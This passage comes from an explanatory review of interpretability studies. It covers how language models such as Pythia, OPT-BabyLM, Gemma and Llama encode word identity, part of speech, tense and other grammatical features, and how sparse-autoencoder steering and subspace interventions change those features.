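We can measure the size of each effect by squaring its values and adding the squares over the four uses. This gives 4 for the word effect (17% of the total), 16 for the class effect (67%) and 4 for the interaction (17%). For whole vectors, we also add the squares over all the coordinates.

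This kind of calculation is called two-way analysis of variance. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) had already applied a similar one to transformers, with context and position in the text as the two factors. Unlike the subtraction test of Starace and colleagues, the calculation puts what all the vectors have in common into μ, so a large shared average can't be mistaken for an effect of word or class.

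### Noise and overlap

Each average comes from a limited number of sentences, so it contains some noise, and squaring the noise would make an effect look larger than it is. To avoid this, Houghton and colleagues randomly divide the occurrences of each word in each class into two halves, calculate the effects separately in each half, and multiply the two estimates.

Suppose the true interaction in some coordinate is zero, but noise makes the estimate +0.3 in one half and −0.2 in the other. Squaring either estimate gives a positive number, 0.09 or 0.04. Multiplying the two estimates gives −0.06, and such products average to zero over many cases because the errors in the two halves are independent. If the true value is 1, the same errors give 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, which is close to the correct square of 1.

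They repeated the random division 200 times to get an interval for each effect. They also checked the method on 252,000 sets of artificial vectors with known effects. With 24 occurrences per word and class and at least 768 dimensions, the median estimate of a true 10% interaction was 10.07%. When there was no interaction, the interval excluded zero in about 5% of cases, as expected.

The second measurement is how much the effects overlap. The researchers project the word effects onto the class direction and calculate what share of their squared length remains. For example, if a word effect is (1, 3) and the class direction is (1, 0), the share is 1/10. They do the same for the interaction effects, projecting them onto the smallest subspace that contains all the word and class effects. They compare both results with projections onto random subspaces of the same dimension.

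### An interaction that nobody planted

To find out what causes an interaction, Houghton and colleagues first used an artificial language with 60 word forms, four classes and 400 contexts. Each form occurred 24 times in each class. The probabilities of the next word depended on a weighted sum of the effects of form, class, their interaction and context. By changing the weights, they could make the interaction strong or leave it out.

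They trained small networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units to predict these probabilities, in 37,800 runs. Some networks were linear, and others used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The measured effects grew with the planted ones, and wider ReLU networks represented more of the interaction.

ReLU networks learned a small interaction even when the language had none. Its median share was 0.56% in the widest layer, but the interval excluded zero in 45% of runs, compared with 5% expected by chance. Linear networks can't do this, because a linear function of two separate contributions keeps them separate.

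A single ReLU unit can produce an interaction between word and class. Suppose "walk" contributes +1 to its input and "plan" −1, while a verb contributes +1 and a noun −1. The inputs are then 2 for "walk" as a verb, 0 for "walk" as a noun, 0 for "plan" as a verb and −2 for "plan" as a noun. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so only "walk" as a verb has a nonzero output. The output has word, class and interaction effects of equal size, even though the input was just the sum of a word effect and a class effect.

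A network can therefore have an interaction between word and class even when the language has no special facts about that word in that class. This supports the usage-based view that learners can have word-specific representations even of fully regular forms. But an interaction that results from ReLU isn't necessarily a stored memory of a particular combination. The size of the interaction in these small networks also isn't a useful baseline for language models, because a transformer applies many nonlinear steps in sequence.

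### Results in six language models

For the main experiment, Houghton and colleagues used the three OPT-BabyLM models and three Pythia models of similar sizes, from 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The OPT-BabyLM models were trained on about 3 billion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text, and the Pythia models on about 300 billion. The test sentences came from six English Universal Dependencies treebanks, with 706,323 words in total.

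They compared nouns with verbs, and subjects with objects. The second comparison used only nouns, so a difference in part of speech couldn't explain its results. Each word had to occur at least ten times in both classes, which left 78 words for the first comparison and 49 for the second. They counted "walk" and "walking" as different words because pooling them would have mixed differences in class with differences in form.

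The table shows the range across the six models at their final layer. The first three rows are shares of the word-by-class averages. The class shares come from the paper's tables, because its main text swaps the two ranges.

| | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word effect | 0.657–0.846 | 0.828–0.904 |
| Class effect | 0.050–0.098 | 0.039–0.078 |
| Interaction | 0.096–0.245 | 0.045–0.094 |
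| Share of word effect along the class direction | 0.35–0.67% | 0.33–0.62% |
| Share of interaction in the word and class subspace | 10.6–23.9% | 7.1–17.9% |
| Same share for a random subspace | 2.1–5.5% | 1.3–3.4% |

The word effect is by far the largest. For nouns and verbs, the interaction is larger than the class effect in every model, while for subjects and objects the two are about equal. Houghton and colleagues suggest that part of speech may be more specific to individual words than grammatical role is.

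These shares leave out the variation between different uses of a word in the same class. When that variation is included, the word effect accounts for 19–38% of the variation in a vector, the class effect for 1–3% and the interaction for 2–8%. The remaining 56–72% comes from the particular context.

The interaction was below 1% at layer 0 in every model, as expected when a word has nearly the same vector in every sentence, and it grew through the layers. In the final layer, the part-of-speech interaction was about twice as large in Pythia (23–24%) as in OPT-BabyLM (10–12%). Pythia's larger training set could explain this, but the two families also differ in the type of training text, the tokenizer and some details of the architecture. Usage-based theory predicts, more specifically, that words with more frequent noun and verb uses have larger interactions, which one could test within a single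 model.

### How separate word and class are

Removing the class direction leaves more than 99% of the word effect intact, and Houghton and colleagues describe the word and class effects as nearly orthogonal. Their overlap is still 4 to 13 times what a random direction would give. This ratio is higher in wider models, mainly because the chance level falls as the number of dimensions grows. In OPT-BabyLM, the overlap itself fell for part of speech, from 0.52% in the smallest model to 0.35% in the largest.

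The researchers divided each coordinate by its standard deviation because a few coordinates in transformers have extreme values that could dominate the result. Without this step, the overlap in the largest Pythia model rises from 0.55% to 2.34%, so the degree of separation depends somewhat on the scaling.

The class direction could lie largely inside the word subspace even though the overlap is small. With 78 words, the word effects can span up to 77 dimensions. If they were spread evenly over these dimensions, any single direction among them would contain only about 1.3% of the word effect. If the class direction does lie inside the word subspace, erasing word identity might remove much of the part-of-speech information, even though erasing part of speech would do little harm to word identity.

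The interaction is less separate. Most of the part-of-speech interaction lies outside the subspace of word and class effects, but 11–24% lies inside it, well above chance. Houghton and colleagues conclude that the interaction overlaps with both effects, but this figure combines the two, so it can't show how much of the overlap is with each.

### Telling a word's uses apart without the shared direction

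The interaction might still carry no useful information about class, so Houghton and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict the class from it. They calculated the average difference between the two classes over all words and removed that direction from every vector. They then trained a separate probe for each word, for example to distinguish "walk" as a noun from "walk" as a verb. Since each probe was trained on only one word, the word effect couldn't help it distinguish the classes.

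| Model | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 90% | 80% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 94% | 84% |

Guessing would give 50%, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50–52%. This test covered only the final layer of the largest model in each family.

We can see how this is possible by adding a second coordinate to the earlier example:

| Use | Full vector | Without the shared class direction |
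|---|---|---|
| walk (noun) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| walk (verb) | (8, 4) | (0, 4) |
| plan (noun) | (2, 4) | (0, 4) |
| plan (verb) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

The nouns average (2, 2) and the verbs (6, 2), so the shared direction is the first coordinate. After removing it, we can still tell the two uses of "walk" apart, and the two uses of "plan" as well. But a high second coordinate means "verb" for "walk" and "noun" for "plan". A linear probe that applies one rule to both words would do no better than chance. (The interaction in this example also has 20% of its squared length in the word and class subspace, within the range found in the models.)

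One objection is that the probe may only detect differences in context, since nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to". The models in this study use only the preceding words, so any difference between two uses of the same token must originate in those words. The important question is whether the model combines the context with the word or carries the context forward in the same way for every word.

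To estimate how much the model carries forward, Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each word's vector from the vector of the word before it. They trained the map on other words, then used it to predict the interaction for the words in the study. It explained only 8–21% of the interaction in the final layer, and a nonlinear map explained little more. Most of the interaction therefore seems to depend on the word itself. However, the map receives only the preceding word's vector, so it could miss information that the model takes directly from earlier in the sentence.

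Differences in meaning are harder to rule out. A "play" in a theatre is less closely related in meaning to what children do when they "play" than a "walk" is to walking. The interaction includes any such difference, even if the model represents each class the same way for every word. A similar problem could arise with subjects and objects if a noun tends to have a different sense in each role. The artificial language avoids this problem because the researchers control every property of its words. In English, one could measure the interaction separately for words whose noun and verb uses have closely related meanings.

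### What one direction per class would miss

Many methods look for a single direction that separates two classes. Houghton and colleagues didn't evaluate these methods, so the consequences described here are inferences from their results.

The shares of the class effect and the interaction determine how much of a word's change from noun to verb follows the direction shared across words. The squared length of the change, averaged over words, is proportional to the sum of the two shares. In Pythia 1.4B, the class effect is 0.086 and the interaction is 0.242, so the shared direction accounts for 0.086/0.328, or 26%, of the average squared length. Across the six models, the figure is 25–43% for nouns and verbs and 37–52% for subjects and objects.

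For this reason, erasure probably leaves some class information behind. With two classes, mean projection and LEACE target only the difference between the class averages. Later layers also receive the word's identity, so they could in principle still distinguish nouns from verbs by using a different rule for each word.

Adding the shared direction to a noun's vector would also only approximate the verb's vector. In the two-coordinate example, the average change from noun to verb is (4, 0). Adding it to the vector for "walk" as a noun gives (6, 0), whereas the model's vector for the verb is (8, 4).

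How much this matters depends on how the model uses the interaction, which a probe can't show. There is some evidence that the class effect matters more for predictions than its size suggests. Houghton and colleagues repeated the decomposition on the models' scores for possible next words. In Pythia 1.4B, the class effect for part of speech rose from 8% of the total in the final layer to 14% in the scores, while the interaction stayed at about 25%. The class effect also rose in the other five models.

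The results cover only English, two grammatical comparisons and two families of models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The 78 and 49 words are also unusual because they occur regularly in both classes. Most words, like "time", occur mostly in one class. For such words, a model can rely mainly on the word's identity. The decomposition also can't measure an interaction without enough examples of both uses.

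The experiments also don't compare part of speech with grammatical role, because they cross each property only with word identity. The same method could compare two grammatical properties by replacing the words with, for example, singular and plural. If a model encoded grammatical number n as (n, 0) for nouns and (0, n) for verbs, as Lasri and colleagues' results for BERT suggest, half of the squared length would belong to number and half to the interaction between number and part of speech.

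## Changing one grammatical feature at a time

Mueller and colleagues tested voice, tense, sentiment and domain (a sentence's subject matter) together in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders to split the models' representations into features, and most features were sensitive to just one of the four properties. But strengthening one feature often changed how the models encoded other properties. Brinkmann and colleagues found far fewer side effects in larger models, although they counted only changes big enough to flip a label.

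### Why properties might share neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why a network might mix unrelated properties in the same neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. This causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

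They trained a small network to squeeze five features f into two numbers x and then recover them:

x = Wf,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

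Rarity matters because a filter that recovers one active feature can fail when two are active together. Suppose the five directions have length one and are 72° apart. If only feature 1 is active, the five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, the dot products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the same filter leaves only feature 2, which is inactive. These errors come from the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix.

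Superposition explains intertwined representations better for rare properties than for common grammatical ones. Nearly every English sentence has a tense and a voice, so those features would interfere constantly if they shared directions. In the toy network, frequent, important features had their own directions. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

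### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It turns a representation h into a longer list of feature activations f, most of which should be zero, and then rebuilds h from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes the network to rebuild each vector from few features. Training doesn't specify which properties the features should represent, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

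Mueller and colleagues compared several designs, including the ReLU SAEs described above. Top-K SAEs keep only the K largest activations, here 128, and set the rest to zero. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between the representations of two sentences.

The ReLU SAEs were not very sparse. In Pythia-70M, they reproduced 99.7% of the variation in the representations, but about 45% of their features were active at a time. The Top-K SAEs reproduced 94% of the variation with 2.4% of their features active. In Gemma-2-2B, the Top-K SAEs reproduced less than 80% of the variation.

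### Sentences with a chosen correlation

To avoid the correlations in ordinary text, Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar in which they controlled all four properties, or concepts. For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is passive, past-tense, neutral and about news. By default, each concept's values are equally common and don't correlate with those of other concepts.

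To create a correlation, they made positive sentiment more common in sentences about science. They trained separate SAEs on data with correlations from 0 to 1, then tested them on sentences without any correlation. Neutral sentences about science would reveal whether a feature had learned "science or positive". In other experiments, they correlated the past tense with the passive voice, and the results were largely the same.

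Linear probes recovered the concepts better than any SAE did, but their performance dropped sharply once the correlation between concepts in their training sentences reached 0.9. When the correlation is that high, as in case A of the example with z₁ and z₂, a classifier can fit its training data well without distinguishing the two concepts.

### One concept per feature, many features per concept

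To measure how SAE features and concepts correspond, Mueller and colleagues trained probes to predict each concept from the features. The importance of feature i for concept j is M[i,j], and the importances for each concept add up to 1.

Disentanglement asks whether a feature predicts only one concept. It divides a feature's importances by their total to get shares P, then computes

Dᵢ = 1 − H(P[i,·])

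where H is the entropy of the shares, scaled so that its maximum is 1. If all of a feature's importance is for one concept, the score is 1. If its importance is equal for all concepts, the score is 0.

Completeness asks whether one feature holds the whole concept, so it uses the column for a concept instead of the row for a feature:

Cⱼ = 1 − H(P[·,j])

A small example shows how one score can be high while the other is low.

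| | Importance for tense | Importance for voice | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0.37 | 1 | |

Every feature predicts one concept, but tense is split between two features. Mueller and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models, with high disentanglement and low completeness. When they limited probes to a fixed number of features, performance levelled off at about 10 features for most SAEs but was still improving at 50 for ReLU SAEs.

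The number of features a concept needs therefore depends partly on the SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a stronger dependence for 15 concepts in image and text embeddings. In ReLU SAEs, combinations of several features captured 13 of the concepts best. When ReLU and Top-K SAEs were compared, a single Top-K feature gave the best result for 12 of the 15. A concept spread over ten features in one SAE therefore isn't necessarily divided into ten parts in the language model itself.

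### Steering one feature

Steering means changing a feature while the model runs and observing what else changes. Mueller and colleagues chose the feature that correlated best with a concept value, such as "past", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They also added back the part of the representation that the SAE had failed to reproduce. For an SAE that rebuilds vectors linearly, the whole operation amounts to

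h + (5·max(fᵢ) − fᵢ)vᵢ

where vᵢ is the feature's direction. The rest of h stays the same, including everything the SAE missed.

A probe on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of each concept value. Steering selectivity is the size of the change in the target value divided by the total size of the changes in other concepts' values:

|change in target| / Σ |change in each value of another concept|

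The denominator leaves out the target concept, so selectivity can exceed 1. For example, if steering "past" changes the log-odds of "past" by 3 and the values of the other concepts by a total of 2, selectivity is 1.5. A related score, independence, measures how much of the change in a concept's value comes from its own feature and how much comes from features for other concepts.

Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective because the features had scored well on disentanglement. The table shows the mean steering selectivity, with the best single feature in brackets.

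| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the target concept, but it also affected many others. A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects add up to 3.4 times the intended effect. Even at 0.84, they add up to 1.2 times the intended effect.

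These totals are less bad than they sound because they cover many values. The example sentences have 11 values: two each for voice and tense, three for sentiment and four for domain. For a tense feature, the denominator covers the nine non-tense values. At a selectivity of 0.29, the average side effect is 38% as large as the intended effect, and at 0.84 it is 13%. A feature that changed all 11 values equally would score 0.11. The ReLU features score higher than that, but they are still far from precise controls.

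Correlation in the training sentences doesn't explain the side effects. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased mean selectivity in four of the six comparisons. When the correlation was perfect, though, steered text tended to change in more than one way. When Mueller and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards science at the start of a fairy tale, it wrote about a girl with a genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on perfectly correlated sentences, the girl had a heart condition and was also "brave".

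The choice of feature could be another cause. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found that most features that detect a concept in the input do not control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their influence on the final-layer probe. The effects were much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

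It may be possible to predict which features will cause side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) finds that simple statistics of a feature can predict them, but that the useful statistics differ between models and SAEs.

### Effects that add up

Steering one feature might affect other concepts because the features interact. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately and added the two effects to predict the effect of steering both at once. They measured changes in the log-odds of science and of positive sentiment at five steering strengths. The R² between predicted and actual changes was at least 0.98 in every case, so the two features barely interacted.

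Effects can add up perfectly and still be unselective:

| Feature steered | Change in "past" | Change in "passive" |
|---|---|---|
| Past | +4 | +2 |
| Passive | +1 | +5 |
| Both | +5 | +7 |

Each feature changes both concepts, but neither changes what the other does. The earlier example in which later layers computed how plural a word was as n + 0.5p worked the same way. Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing that two mechanisms' subspaces don't interact isn't enough to establish that the mechanisms are independent. Researchers also have to change each one and observe the output.

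The additive result is less surprising than the R² suggests. Each layer of these models adds its output to the vector it receives, so a direction added in the middle layer also reaches the final layer unchanged. A linear probe there responds to two such additions with the sum of its responses to each, unless the layers in between make the two interact. Mueller and colleagues trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the final layer itself, where added directions can hardly interact, and the R² for these autoencoders was 1.00 throughout. The ReLU and Top-K results are more informative because those features passed through several layers.

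### How much the side effects show

The probe that measures the side effects may overstate them. On ordinary sentences, it detected the concepts it was trained on very accurately and did no better than chance on others, so it wasn't just confusing the concepts. But setting a feature to five times its highest activation produces a vector unlike any in the probe's training data. Canby and colleagues faced the same difficulty in the erasure experiments, with probes that weren't trained on altered vectors. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much the log-odds change merely because the original vector has moved so far.

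The probe also reads the final layer, not the text the model writes. Mueller and colleagues give examples of steered text, but their scores don't measure how often a reader would notice an accidental change in tense or voice.

The artificial sentences make every label certain and allow exact control over correlation, but they are much less varied than the text researchers usually train SAEs on, which may have made the features worse. In the experiment with past tense and passive voice, SAEs trained on ordinary text recovered the past tense far better than those trained on the artificial sentences, especially in Gemma-2-2B.

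Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that four concepts is a small number, and only two of them, tense and voice, are grammatical. Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B are small models, so larger ones may not show the same side effects.

### Changing one attribute in RAVEL

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used Llama2-7B's answers, rather than a probe, to measure whether changing one attribute affected others. Their benchmark covers entities such as cities and verbs, each with several attributes. To change a city's continent, for example, they replaced part of the representation of "Paris" with the corresponding part from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French.

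The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share in which other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

Replacing the whole vector scored about 40%. SAEs scored 48.6% on cities, verbs and other items that were not used to find the features, and 46.8% on new prompts. The best method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), scored 60.1% and 65.6% on the same two tests. MDAS learns a subspace by training directly for both goals, while the original method, DAS, trains only for the intended change.

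An intervention that did nothing would score nearly 50%, because other attributes would almost always stay the same. By this measure, the SAEs were no better than leaving the model alone. One reason may be that Huang and colleagues didn't add back what the SAE failed to reproduce, so poor reconstruction could have caused some of the damage.

Verbs gave the weakest results. The table shows scores on new prompts, in percent.

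| Method | Past tense: Cause | Past tense: Iso | Third-person singular: Cause | Third-person singular: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 77.3 | 16.8 | 73.7 | 16.2 |
| DAS | 93.3 | 8.7 | 89.7 | 7.4 |
| MDAS | 17.3 | 74.2 | 24.3 | 70.3 |

No method in the table could reliably change a verb's past tense without changing its other attributes. MDAS left the other attributes intact mainly because it failed to make the intended change. In RAVEL, the past tense of "walk" is the word "walked", and the task is to replace it with the past tense of another verb, such as "talked". The easiest way to do that is to make the model treat "walk" as "talk", which also changes the third-person form to "talks". The result shows that a verb's forms are tied to its identity, as one would expect. It provides little evidence about whether past and present can be switched without affecting number, because the task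 doesn't test tense as a grammatical category.

The results for cities better show what training can achieve. Moving from DAS to MDAS raised the Iso score on new prompts from 41% to 86% but lowered the Cause score from 75% to 55%. Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language, were still hard to separate. The same pairs were hard for all five supervised methods, so the difficulty probably comes from the model or from the facts, since a city's country largely determines its language.

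### Grammatical features shared across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) steered tense, number and gender in Llama-3-8B, a mainly English model, and Aya-23-8B, which supports 23 languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of each model.

They first trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each language, using Universal Dependencies, and found the 32 features that influenced each probe most. Languages shared up to half of these features for the same concept. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. In Llama-3-8B, removing every feature that at least two languages shared reduced the probes' accuracy to 61% on average, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%.

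Different concepts shared fewer features, 13.9% on average, but masculine and singular shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this higher overlap to words that express both, such as the French pronoun "il". Masculine and singular also occur together in the probes' training text, so the overlap doesn't prove that the model itself uses the same features for both.

To test whether they could control the model's output, they had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they steered a single feature. They then fed the translation back into the unaltered model and checked whether the probes' labels had changed. This is closer to a test of behaviour than reading the steered vector is, because the change has to appear in the text.

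Changing one feature was often enough to switch the intended concept, though for some concepts it often failed. These failures fit the low completeness that Mueller and colleagues found. Side effects were generally very rare. Brinkmann and colleagues measured them by the share of translations in which no other concept's label changed.

This measure misses some side effects that steering selectivity includes. Suppose steering tense moves the log-odds for tense from −4 to 4 and also lowers the log-odds of plural from 3 to 1. The label for number stays plural, so Brinkmann and colleagues would count no side effect, whereas steering selectivity would include the change of 2. Their measure also counts an intervention that changes nothing as free of side effects. The two studies may therefore have found similar shifts inside the models and described them differently.

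Unlike Mueller and colleagues, Brinkmann and colleagues also selected each feature by hand for its clear meaning and tuned the steering strength. Even so, steering sometimes produced degenerate text, and the right strength varied with the concept and the language. Some features that strongly affected a probe had less effect on what the model wrote.

### One direction for a rule of syntax

Tense and number mark individual words, but researchers have also looked for directions that control the structure of a whole sentence. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) studied sentences in which "what" stands for a missing object later on. Most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", but not "I know what she hates art and loves". Both take the object out of the second of two joined verb phrases, which linguists call extraction. Its acceptability varies by degrees, and across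 25 language models, how strongly a model predicted the missing object correlated with human ratings at 0.54–0.80.

In GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B, Boguraev and Mahowald used DAS to learn single directions that control this expectation. If b is the vector in a sentence where extraction sounds wrong, s is the vector in one where it sounds right, and a is the learned direction, the intervention is

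b + ((s − b)·a)a

The intervention replaces only the component along direction a. The model then tends to treat the ungrammatical sentence as if its object could be missing. The same directions work on verb phrases that weren't used to learn them. The positions of other phrases along these directions track how readily the model allows extraction. Training on swapped labels serves as a control.

In another experiment, directions learned from simpler sentences, such as "I saw what she got", had more effect on joined verb phrases when the model already allowed extraction from those phrases. The model therefore seems to use the same mechanism in both kinds of sentence and to block it, to varying degrees, where extraction sounds bad.

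Boguraev and Mahowald investigated what one of the blocking directions in GPT-2 represents by measuring where 100,000 short passages from old books fell along it. At the end associated with good extraction, "and" tended to join connected events, as in "crept up and stolen". At the other end, it tended to join items in a list, such as "books and papers", and words like "or" and "nor" also appeared. The researchers suggest that the model represents "and" differently in the two uses.

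The direction could also reflect the kind of verb that comes before "and". Many of the good examples begin with a verb that has no object, such as "looked down", while the bad ones often begin with a verb and its object. Boguraev and Mahowald used only 16 phrases to learn and check the blocking directions, and a simple classifier could sort all 16 correctly from the average word vector of the first verb phrase. They say they can't rule out such surface differences as an explanation.

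They also didn't measure what else changes when a sentence's representation moves along the direction. DAS optimizes only for the intended change, and in RAVEL many other attributes changed too. A single direction may be enough to make a model accept extraction and still affect the tense, number or meaning of the verbs. One could test this by applying the same intervention to sentences where the next word depends on subject-verb agreement and checking whether the model still predicts the right form.
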